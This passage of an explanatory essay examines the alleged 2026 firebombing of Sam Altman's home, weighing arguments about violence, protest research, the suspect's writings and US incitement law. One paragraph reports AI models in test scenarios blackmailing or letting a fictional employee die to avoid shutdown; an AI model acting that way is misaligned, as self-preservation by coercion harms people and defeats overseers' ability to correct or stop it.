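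As Soares put it in a line Zvi quotes, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." The size of the danger makes it more important to choose a strategy that works. It isn't in itself a reason to do something extreme, though critics tend to treat it as one. Violence would discredit the people who warn about the danger, which would make everyone less safe if they are right.

Alioto, who thinks they are wrong, gave Shapira similar advice, telling him to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, not the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed the US Capitol. He added that Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had ensured that no one would ever credit him with a good idea.

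The Weather Underground bombed the Capitol in 1971 over the war in Laos, not nuclear weapons, and the world's nuclear arsenals shrank mainly because the Cold War ended. Violence can draw attention to an idea without achieving what its supporters want. *The Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's manifesto in 1995 after he threatened more bombings, and the manifesto still has readers, but he came nowhere near his goal of bringing down industrial society.

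Some readers of the LessWrong essay doubted that violence would hurt the whole movement. One argued that any violence would probably come from a separate faction, and that the most radical environmentalists had not done much harm to mainstream climate campaigners. That is partly right, though a few cases of arson and tree-spiking made "ecoterrorism" a common word. The reaction to the firebombing suggests that doomers would be hurt more than climate campaigners were. Critics blamed everyone who warns of extinction for the alleged act of a man whose known tie to PauseAI was 34 messages on its public forum.

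Another reader objected that people who favor terrorism will not openly correct an essay against it, so its mistakes survive and spread. The essay's author agreed and described asking two AI systems to look for errors. One of them suggested adding the best case for violence, which the author had left out for fear that somebody would quote it out of context. The near-unanimity of published opinion on this subject is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the reasons behind that opinion have to be judged on their merits.

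Yudkowsky adds an argument for young people who may feel goaded. Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, taunt doomers for not being violent. He argues that they would be afraid to do so if they thought violence could hurt AI companies, so the taunts are evidence that violence helps the accelerationists. This is a guess about motives, since someone may taunt an opponent just to expose a supposed hypocrisy, without considering who would benefit from an attack. But it may still persuade readers who would not be moved by moral arguments.

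### Research on whether violent protest works

Yudkowsky also wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that "statistics show" movements committed to nonviolence reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police. He did not say which statistics he meant, and several readers asked for them.

The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. The figures support Yudkowsky's general statement, but they come from large movements to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence, which are very different from a campaign for an AI treaty. People may also be more likely to take up arms where peaceful protest has no chance, in which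 case the violent campaigns faced worse odds from the start.

Researchers have used rain to try to isolate the effect of protests on voting. *Do protests work?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the method. Protesters often stay home when it rains, so unexpected rain on the day of a planned protest works somewhat like a lottery for which places have a protest. If places that stayed dry later vote differently from places where it rained, the protest is a likely reason.

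The political scientist Omar Wasow applied this method to the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. In a 2020 article, he estimated that violent protest moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent in the 1968 presidential election, probably enough to decide it. The review rates this part of Wasow's work as medium quality.

The same method suggests that peaceful protest can succeed. Rain on April 15, 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, lowered the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by about one percentage point. The researchers tested 627 other dates and found that rain had as large an effect on almost none of them. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar check, because rain appeared to affect the vote in six of nine periods that the researchers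 had chosen because it shouldn't have mattered then. The method can evidently mislead, and Wasow's wide range of estimates is another reason for caution. The reviewer also disclosed having donated to PauseAI US and hoping to find that protests work.

Laboratory experiments give a weaker result for violence. In 2021, Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read news reports about real or invented protests and then said how they felt about the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.19 to a gain of 0.12. This is evidence that violence fails to win people over, but it doesn't show that violence drives them away.

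After reviewing this literature, a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay was 90 percent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 percent confident that violent protest doesn't, but put the chance that violence makes things worse at only 40 percent. Another reader was surprised that the commenter was so confident, given how poor the data were.

Others thought that researchers had measured the wrong thing. One reader objected that people will say they dislike a group described as violent, but that a successful violent group can frighten them into keeping quiet or blaming its opponents. The reader also suspected that few academics want to write or approve a paper concluding that violence works. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) also object that earlier research relied largely on public support as a stand-in for success. They instead use data from 138 countries to examine whether governments granted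 what protesters demanded, and argue that repeated waves of riots can exhaust a government until it gives way.

Their work challenges the blanket claim that violence fails. But it offers little encouragement to a lone arsonist, who cannot wear down a government with years of rioting. Even if frequent unrest sometimes wins concessions from one state, doomers want a ban that every state observes.

Readers also pointed out that the American revolutionaries won by force and that some former members of the Weather Underground later obtained university posts. Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to states with functioning police, which arguably excludes eighteenth-century revolutions. The university posts show that some members did well afterward, but they don't show that the bombings achieved what the group wanted.

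None of these studies examined attacks by individuals on company executives. Yudkowsky cited "the numbers" for the finding that terrorism usually doesn't work, but they don't support a claim that strong. His account of how the AI industry replaces people, money and ideas supports his claim much better than the research on protest does.

### Whether the restraint is only tactical

Even if Yudkowsky is right that an attack would accomplish nothing, a critic can answer that he has only explained why violence is impractical, and that he would presumably favor it if it worked. One of the posts Zvi collected makes this argument, claiming that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for avoiding smaller acts of violence is that they are less effective.

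The charge fits some writing on the subject. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives eighteen practical reasons against violence and no moral one. It treats even the deaths that might follow from damage to computers used by hospitals as a problem chiefly because they would outrage the public. Practical objections lapse if the facts change. Someone with no other kind would have none left if one person really did hold a secret that nobody else could rediscover.

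Mowshowitz replies that people emphasize that violence is ineffective because this isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. He says that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, but he thinks it absurd to treat anyone who omits this statement as a would-be murderer. He compares the demand for it to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and resenting having to ask.

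A person who is considering an attack has probably set ordinary morality aside already, so telling him that he will fail may do more good than telling him that he is wicked. But as one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* observed, other people become uneasy when they hear a long explanation of why terrorism wouldn't work from someone who could have said that it is wrong. They suspect that a speaker who doesn't give the expected moral answer might do anything.

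The same commenter reported that when people asked Yudkowsky whether he was saying that terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he denied it and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

In that essay, Yudkowsky observes that people who seize power usually believe they are doing it for everyone's benefit. He suggests that evolution produced this conviction because it helped our ancestors get power, whether or not anyone else benefited. If so, a person's feeling that some ruthless act would serve the common good is poor evidence that it would. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and thinks people should protect themselves with fixed rules, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

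Yudkowsky expects some people to object that the rule doesn't apply when an act really is beneficial and doesn't merely seem so. He answers that a faulty judgment feels the same as a sound one to the person making it, so the rule has to hold exactly when that person feels sure.

Yudkowsky tests the idea on a familiar puzzle, in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. A human could reply that nobody with a human brain can be that certain. He admits that this reply feels like a dodge, since life can force terrible choices on people, but says he still keeps to the prohibitions that let humans live together in peace. He would not impose them on an artificial mind with reliable judgment, which might be right to sacrifice one person for five.

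Yudkowsky published the essay more than seventeen years before the firebombing, which is good evidence against the charge that his restraint is a recent pose. The essay also sets the limit on justified action that Schachtel said was missing. Schachtel's essay in Dossier assumes that a person who judges actions by their consequences must do whatever they calculate will turn out best. Yudkowsky holds that humans who reason this way about murder bring about terrible consequences, so someone who cares about consequences should refuse to make the calculation.

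Yudkowsky's rule does not satisfy a critic who wants him to say that murder is wrong in itself. He says plainly that he still reasons from consequences, but applies that reasoning to rules rather than individual acts. He would therefore have to approve of a killing by a being that could be trusted to weigh the consequences correctly.

Mowshowitz's position is an absolute rule, which avoids this difficulty but raises others. Many people who think it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five are less sure when the number is eight billion. Mowshowitz also exempts the state's enforcement of its laws from his condemnation, and readers objected that states began in violence and that people have had to rebel against corrupt ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I and added that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will refrain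 from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

That is an appeal to self-defense, which most moral codes allow, and it is the most serious challenge to a flat rule against private violence. But the threat usually has to be immediate, there must be no peaceful way to avoid it, and the force must have some prospect of stopping it. A man asleep at home is not about to kill anyone, and burning down his house would not prevent the danger that doomers describe. Effectiveness is therefore part of the moral question. A person who says an attack would save nobody is rejecting the only excuse anyone could offer for it, so critics are wrong to treat that statement as merely tactical.

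Doubt about one's own judgment is a stronger reason to reject violence when the stakes are enormous, because people are then most inclined to make excuses for themselves. But a doomer who distrusts human judgment enough to rule out murder should also be wary of a p(doom) of 95 percent and of a plan to bomb data centers.

A forecast or a proposed treaty differs from a firebombing because other people can check it before anyone acts on it. They can dispute the reasoning, and governments can reject the proposal. When a man decides on his own to throw a firebomb, no one gets to correct his reasoning first. For the same reason, Yudkowsky can consistently support airstrikes ordered by governments and oppose firebombs, even if the airstrikes are a bad idea.

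The argument from belief to violence would also apply to AI optimists. Some accelerationists say that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. If high stakes were enough to justify violence, an accelerationist who sincerely believed this would have to attack people who campaign for a pause. Critics of doomers would rightly reject that conclusion. Similarly, millions of people believe that abortion kills children, but only a few have attacked clinics. Those attacks show that a belief can contribute to violence without requiring it.

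Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, rather than Yudkowsky, eventually addressed Schachtel's question about what happens if democracy fails. One asked what people should do when the law refuses to act. Another replied that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, the result would be extinction, "Hopefully, dying with some dignity." The second reader added that private violence would mean fighting the American and Chinese armed forces, which would be much harder than winning the political battle.

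## What is known about how the suspect came to act

Moreno-Gama's belief that AI will cause human extinction may have helped push him toward violence, though holding that belief doesn't commit anyone to it. Most of the evidence about him comes from journalists, a podcast that interviewed him, his own essays and two protest groups whose forums he used. Only the document that police say they took from him on April 10 appears in a court filing.

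### How he came to fear extinction

Moreno-Gama gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Andy Mills in late January 2026. The Last Invention released it after the attack as *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). He said he grew up in the suburbs, got an iPad in elementary school and argued with strangers in YouTube comments. He was a high-school sophomore when ChatGPT appeared, and was delighted that he could use it to cheat on his schoolwork. Then he grew curious about how it worked and began watching videos about the dangers of AI. He could not remember the first one, but thought it was probably Yudkowsky's.

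In a written account for Longview Investigations, which makes the podcast, Mills reports that Moreno-Gama said he was drawn in by the arguments of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Connor Leahy, who founded an AI safety company. He thought their opponents rarely had good answers, which he said "began to really worry me".

He started warning his family and, by his own description, became annoying about it. His mother suggested that he join an organization, and in 2024 he joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. By this account he was already convinced when he joined, though PauseAI may have strengthened his belief.

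### What he wrote on the protest groups' forums

The suspect posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server in about two years, according to the group's figures in Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator replied that PauseAI would ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI says that its moderators had found one of his 34 messages ambiguous and that none explicitly called for violence. It banned his account only after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, which PauseAI describes as its normal procedure after a ban, but stopped when they realized that investigators might want them.

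A warning was a reasonable response to the December message, because campaigners of every kind say it is time to act and the suspect had named no target. PauseAI's description of the other messages is harder to check, and the group has an obvious interest in how those messages are seen.

He was more direct with Stop AI. In a statement on X, reported by Goldman, the group said he had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI said only that this happened several months before the attack. Mills's team saw the question independently and contacted him because of it.

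One of Mills's reporters then messaged him privately to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man arrested for the December 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson.

Accounts differ on where the suspect made this remark. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion article, cites *The Wall Street Journal* for the claim that he made it in "online chats", and Mills himself called it a post when he raised it on the podcast. But Longview Investigations describes a direct message to a reporter. If Longview is right, the most explicit thing the suspect is known to have said before the attack went to a journalist, and neither protest group had a chance to respond.

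### The interview

When Mills asked about the remark, Moreno-Gama played it down, saying that people talk that way all the time and that he would rather be provocative than promote violence. He wanted a cap or a moratorium on new data centers, and he said activists must exhaust all peaceful means, such as protesting and sharing information, before they even think about violence. Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary if the industry kept going. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama answered, "no comment".

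Mills also asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman. He said no, calling it impractical and not worth it because AI executives have unlimited resources and one person would have little effect. According to Longview Investigations, he said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it".

The suspect's stated reason for not killing Altman was that removing one person changes nothing, a practical argument that Yudkowsky and others also stress. If the charges are true, that reason restrained him for less than three months. This is one case, and he may have been ill by then, but it supports the readers who wanted doomers to say that murder is wrong as well as useless.

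### The essays

Between January and March, he published six long posts on Substack, a newsletter platform, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* credits the San Francisco Chronicle with first reporting on them.

The more conventional of the two best-known posts, *AI Existential Risk* (Moreno-Gama, 2026), reads like a college paper. Moreno-Gama argues that AI is improving exponentially and will soon automate AI research, and that its makers cannot make it share human interests. He supports the second claim with experiments by the AI company Anthropic, in which models in invented scenarios blackmailed a fictional employee or let him die to avoid being shut down. He concludes that extinction is "nearly certain" and invites readers to challenge either premise.

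He proposes lawful remedies. He wants governments to halt data center construction, close existing centers under supervision, make a deal with China and sign treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He asks readers to spread information, campaign and protest. But his tone is harsher than his proposals. He calls doing nothing "akin to suicide" and ends by saying it is pathetic to let evil happen.

Moreno-Gama sounds quite different in the other post, *A Eulogy for Man*. He mourns a humanity he believes is about to disappear, with long passages on bears, evolution and the origins of laughter. He closes with two figures he admires, the Martyr and the Warrior. The Martyr, whose model is Jesus, is willing to die for an idea. The Warrior is also willing to kill for one, and fights in wars because he thinks the world will benefit.

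Moreno-Gama admits that a Warrior may discover he "killed a person for no reason", because nothing changed afterward. He calls this perhaps a fate worse than death, says every Warrior must accept the possibility, and asks readers to "follow the spirit of these archetypes". He names no target, and the passage is vague enough to describe soldiers. In hindsight, he seems to be preparing himself to act despite the doubt he had expressed to Mills.

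eWeek says that his tone hardened over time. The dates fit that only loosely. He had made the remark about "Luigi-ing" before the interview, in which he retreated from it, and he recommended treaties and protest in public during the same winter. He seems to have held both views at once, or to have moved back and forth between them.

### The document

The police account of the document comes from the affidavit by FBI agent Villalobos, who says Moreno-Gama apparently wrote it and emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. The document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that since he was going to advocate that others kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example". Names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors followed.

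The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", is about the danger of AI. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, and it describes his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

This is the only item in the record that openly calls for lawless violence, and the suspect allegedly wrote it himself. The public has seen only a few sentences of it. Villalobos states that the affidavit contains only the facts needed to show probable cause, so she may have left out the parts that would reveal most about what he had read.

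### What he had read

Moreno-Gama clearly drew on Yudkowsky's ideas. He mentioned Yudkowsky to Mills, agreed that he shared Yudkowsky and Soares's fear, and recommended their book to his readers. However, the podcast's producers chose the recordings of Yudkowsky that appear in the interview, so those clips are not evidence of what Moreno-Gama had watched.

Moreno-Gama also cites the mathematician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines, figures on AI progress from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, Anthropic's blackmail study, and predictions by Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. RealClearMarkets says that he quoted Amodei in his "manifesto", but the quotation is in the Substack essay. The passages that Villalobos quotes from the manifesto don't mention Amodei.

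No public evidence connects him to the TIME article. Neither of his essays mentions it or airstrikes, and neither do the passages in the affidavit. His closest reference is to the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause, which Yudkowsky had declined to sign. He could have come across the idea of bombing data centers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares accept it as a last resort against a country that defies a ban. He recommended the book, but that doesn't prove he finished it, and his own plan was to close data centers and monitor them. A trial could still produce new evidence, since investigators presumably have his devices and the whole document.

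### Whether the ideas shaped his motive

The claim that doom rhetoric caused the attack may mean that the ideas shaped Moreno-Gama's motive, that he would not have attacked without them, or that violent wording in particular moved him. Each of these needs separate evidence. The case for the first is good because, if he wrote what the authorities attribute to him, he presented an attack on an AI executive as a response to impending extinction.

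Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, sees the attack as the result of a long radicalization. She told Goldman that when prominent doomers keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if this drives someone to extreme action. She thinks apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people looking for a purpose "even without explicit calls for violence". She made the same point about Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, who she said never advocates violence but raises "the stakes about doom".

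Moreno-Gama's account of himself supports much of Weiss-Blatt's explanation. He was young and anxious, he wanted to do something about his fear, and he had learned that fear from the people she criticizes. But he apparently believed in the danger for more than a year before he is known to have mentioned violence, so her explanation accounts better for his belief than for his later talk of violence.

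Events in the AI industry may have contributed to the change. Moreno-Gama opens his argument with Google's release of Gemini 3 and the "code red" that OpenAI declared in response, which he took as proof that progress had not stalled. Both happened in the weeks before he wrote that it was time to act. The release of a better model can further frighten someone who already expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, even without new rhetoric.

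Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against treating everyone who raises the alarm about AI as one movement. He separates people who want to destroy technology violently from those who want regulation or a pause. He also thinks that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, violence. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers who in his account began breaking machines after nobody listened to them. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

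Lubrano's work covers other grievances besides the fear of extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, summarizes the three kinds he describes: material ones such as lost jobs, a loss of meaning and human identity, and the fear that technology threatens humanity or nature as a whole. Moreno-Gama clearly had the last of these. He fits less well into the movements Lubrano studies, which are insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism, because he told Mills that he opposed only artificial general intelligence and accepted chatbots and AI for scientific research.

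*Beyond Misuse* extends Lubrano's framework to people outside any movement and explains anti-AI violence by social conditions. It argues that comparable grievances have turned violent when people saw a tangible harm and thought they had no legitimate way to stop it. Moreno-Gama complained to Mills that the public had never consented to the risk and that accelerationists would never allow a vote because they would lose it. But he was also recommending protest and new laws, so he had not given up on legitimate means in January. The article presents a theoretical framework and doesn't test its explanation against data.

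Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano disagree more about what to do than about Moreno-Gama. On her account, campaigners should tone down their rhetoric, while on his, governments should take the complaints seriously, and telling campaigners to be quiet could make matters worse. A single attack is not enough evidence to show which of them is right.

### Whether he would have attacked without them

A belief can influence an attack even if the attack could have happened without it. The suspect's choice of Altman and then OpenAI's headquarters is hard to explain unless he feared or hated AI. But he could have learned that fear from many people besides Yudkowsky, and several other things may have mattered as much.

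Hatred of Altman himself was one factor. Moreno-Gama describes AI executives as probably sociopathic and repeats unproven accusations that Altman committed grave crimes. None of this follows from the argument about extinction. In Yudkowsky's account, an executive's character hardly matters because a replacement would carry on the same work. Moreno-Gama's hostility was already months old when a critical magazine profile appeared. Altman initially suspected that the profile had provoked the attack, according to The Decoder.

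The defense attributes his actions to mental illness. His parents said in a statement that he was a loving person who had recently been suffering from a mental illness, and Ward, his public defender, called him a young man "who got lost", ABC7 San Francisco reported. Mills had found him "earnest" and "cogent" in January, but an edited 20-minute recording cannot rule out illness, and his condition could have changed before April. His language may also have changed. In *AI Existential Risk* he insisted that the mind needs no soul, whereas the letter to Altman refers to a divine sign. This is weak evidence of a change, since people without religious beliefs also use such phrases.

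A person can be both mentally ill and motivated by ideology. The psychologists Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015) compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with a sample who belonged to groups. About 32 percent of the lone actors had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3 percent of the group members, though all of them had an ideological cause. A psychotic man who believes that AI will kill everyone may act on that belief when a healthy man would not, and in that case both the illness and the belief were necessary for the act.

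Mangione may have given Moreno-Gama a method. Yudkowsky's writing offers no model for attacking an executive, but Thompson's killing does, and many people approved of it. Emerson College pollsters found in the month of the killing that 41 percent of voters under 30 called it acceptable, compared with 17 percent of all voters. Moreno-Gama had noticed this approval, and his alleged wish to "lead by example" suggests he hoped for imitators. Thompson's killing had nothing to do with AI, so someone with almost any grievance could take from it the idea of shooting an executive.

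Blaming the attacks on a general rise in tolerance for political violence is harder, because polls often overstate that tolerance and even an accurate figure for one year would not show a rise. In four survey experiments with 4,904 people, Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that vague questions and inattentive answers had inflated earlier results. Correcting for both lowered the typical estimate of support for partisan violence from 18.5 percent to 2.9 percent.

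#### The Zizians and Sam Kirchner

Critics often mention two earlier cases as signs of a pattern. One is the Zizians, a small, cult-like group around Ziz LaSota, who came out of the rationalist community, an online movement in which worry about AI is common. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, links the group to six deaths and writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams adds that LaSota does not represent the rationalists as a whole.

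The six deaths do not look like an attempt to stop AI. The dead were a landlord in California, the parents of one of LaSota's associates, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own members. None of them ran an AI company, and nobody attacked a laboratory. The group also had its own doctrines about veganism, the halves of the brain and never giving in to threats. The case shows that people immersed in talk of AI doom can become violent, but it has little in common with the attack on Altman's house.

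Sam Kirchner's case is much closer. He and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. According to Techdirt, Stop AI adopted slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" while calling itself nonviolent.

In November 2025 Kirchner, then 27, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during a dispute. RealClearMarkets, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that Kirchner had said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. Techdirt reports that he missed a court hearing on November 21 and that a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in the spring of 2026.

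Kirchner allegedly threatened the same company as Moreno-Gama, in the same city and over the same fear. But Kirchner had been an organizer who risked arrest for the cause and then lost faith in peaceful protest, while Moreno-Gama was a marginal figure who posted occasionally. Nobody has accused Kirchner of carrying out an attack on OpenAI. Twelve days after Kirchner missed his hearing, Moreno-Gama wrote that it was time to act. He may have heard the news, but no published evidence connects the two men.

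Kirchner's case also casts some doubt on the hope that activism keeps desperate people safe by giving them something peaceful to do, since he had been an activist for years. But his colleagues noticed the change in him, and people who feared what he might do called the police. Nobody is known to have called the police about Moreno-Gama.

#### Apocalyptic belief

Abrams argues that people who expect the apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She points out that the Islamic State used prophecies of the end times to justify its brutality, and that white supremacist "accelerationists" (unrelated to AI accelerationists) attack people and infrastructure to hasten the collapse of the existing order. In her view, people who believe the end is near no longer feel bound by ordinary moral rules, and this frame of mind led Moreno-Gama to attack.

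She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone, so much else has to be present before such a belief leads to violence. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expect Armageddon and refuse to serve in armies. The Islamic State ordered its followers to kill, so its example cannot show what prophecy does without such orders.

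One difference supports Abrams, though. Most religious believers think God will end the world and they can't prevent it, whereas doomers say identifiable companies are bringing about extinction and people can still stop them. This gives a frightened reader someone to blame and a reason to act quickly, which religious prophecy usually doesn't. Abrams reports no experiment that isolates the effect of this kind of belief, so her claim about Moreno-Gama remains a plausible inference from other movements.

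### Whether violent wording made the difference

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe (2014) ran the best-known experiments on violent language. He conducted three before the 2010 midterm elections, two with nationally representative samples and one with local participants. He randomly assigned people to see one of two versions of the same political advertisements, one with mild violent metaphors, such as politicians "fighting" for a cause, and one with neutral words. He then asked participants whether they supported violence against political authorities.

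The metaphors increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among the public as a whole. This is evidence that wording can matter, and it should worry anyone with a large young audience, because speakers cannot choose which young people read their words.

The experiments fall well short of explaining a firebombing. Kalmoe measured what people said in a survey shortly after seeing an advertisement, while Moreno-Gama allegedly acted after years of reading and weeks of preparation. Kalmoe also did not test forecasts of extinction or proposals for airstrikes. A calm statement that everyone will probably die contains no violent metaphor, but it may be much more disturbing than a politician's promise to fight.

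Weiss-Blatt's theory is that a forecast of doom can radicalize people by itself, without violent wording. If she is right, Moreno-Gama would have been just as frightened if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike", as Alioto wished he had. The violent phrase known to have caught Moreno-Gama's imagination was "Luigi-ing", which he did not get from the literature on AI risk.

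## Whether speakers are answerable for an attack they did not ask for

Moreno-Gama learned to fear extinction partly from people who never asked him to attack anyone. Critics who hold those people responsible rarely say in what sense. They might mean that a court should punish the speakers or order them to pay damages, or that the speakers deserve blame even if they broke no law. They might also mean only that the speakers were careless and should talk differently from now on, which could be true even if they don't deserve blame for the attack.

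### The accusers

Krishnan, the White House adviser, posted his accusation on April 12, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a day before prosecutors filed the federal complaint. He wrote that doomers should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". In the rest of the sentence, which Feiner quotes in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, Krishnan told them not to "just rely on" condemning the attack and calling it irrational.

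Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same White House, made a more serious charge. He wrote that many "safetyists", his word for people in AI safety, regard "some amount of rogue violence" as an acceptable tradeoff, according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026). A person who knowingly accepts violence as a consequence of their campaign shares the guilt for it. But Ball was describing what other people privately think, and the quotation names none of them.

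Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was more guarded. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Lehane complained of two extremes: people who promise everyone a beach house, and doomers with a "dark view of humanity". Few people would deny that ideas have consequences, and Lehane did not say who was to blame for the fire.

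The fullest case for holding speakers answerable came from Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, a startup investor that Altman once led. His *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* groups the firebombing with the Indianapolis shooting and the threats that led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025, and calls them "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Tan also blames the donors who funded the ideology, the newspapers that covered it sympathetically and the politicians who treated it as respectable. He argues that this amplification led a 20-year-old to think of firebombing a house as self-defense.

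Tan's pattern is weaker than it looks because there is no evidence that the Indianapolis gunman feared extinction. Tan also writes that Moreno-Gama held "six community roles" at PauseAI, while the group says he had no role. Both may be literally true, because a "role" on Discord is a tag on a user's account and need not involve any duties. A more serious allegation is that PauseAI's moderators once deleted a member's warning about violent rhetoric instead of acting on it. If that happened, the group itself failed, and critics could fault it for that whatever they think of its beliefs.

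The most damaging quotation in Tan's essay comes from a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Tan says the spokesperson told people on camera to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". If he quotes the remark fairly, it is a call for lawless violence, unlike anything in the TIME article. It would also count against Shapira's claim that no leader of the movement has ever made such a call. But Tan does not name the speaker or give the rest of the remark, and nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama heard it.

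Shapira debated the accusation on his show on April 16, two days before the episode with Alioto. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence”?*, Shapira (2026) introduces his guest, Steven Balik, as an activist short seller, an investor who bets against companies and publicly argues that their shares are overpriced. After Balik gave his opening position, they discussed Yudkowsky, the Zizians and escalating rhetoric, and spent almost seven minutes on who is responsible for the violence. Shapira then attempted an ideological Turing test, in which he tried to state Balik's view well enough for Balik to accept it as his own. They found some common ground near the end and closed by discussing how to calm things down.

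Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", apparently a blend of "esoteric" and "terrorist". Balik had already used "esoterrorism" in the title of an October 2025 essay, so he did not invent the word in response to the firebombing. A terrorist, in the ordinary sense, intends to cause violence, so applying the label literally to Yudkowsky requires evidence that he intends this. His long record of arguing against private violence is evidence that he does not.

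### What American law counts as incitement

Krishnan and Tan both spoke of incitement, but neither accused a doomer of a crime. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that some other critics wanted the government to arrest people for what they had said. Such a prosecution would almost certainly fail under American law.

The main rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to a rally, where a cameraman filmed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. The leader said in a speech that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

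The justices held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The First Amendment therefore protects the speech unless the speaker advocated force or lawbreaking, was trying to make it happen right away, and was likely to succeed.

The imminence requirement is strict. *In defense of fiery words*, an essay from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, describes an antiwar demonstrator who promised during a protest to take the street "later". In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction too, because he had not directed his words at anyone in particular or threatened immediate violence.

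Yudkowsky advocated force in the TIME article, some of it arguably illegal under international law, but he asked governments, not readers, to use it. He was therefore not trying to bring about an attack like the firebombing. The article also appeared three years and twelve days before the firebombing, too long for any court to consider the attack imminent when he wrote.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional prediction, with no threat or instruction. It advocates nothing, so the incitement test does not apply to it. One commentary on the Klan case, also titled *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, attributes the speech's protection to its conditional wording, which the book's title shares. But conditional wording alone would not protect a speaker. "If he comes out, shoot him" could easily be incitement when someone says it to an armed crowd.

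Even the remark about burning down laboratories would probably be lawful, unless the speaker wanted viewers to act immediately and had reason to think they would.

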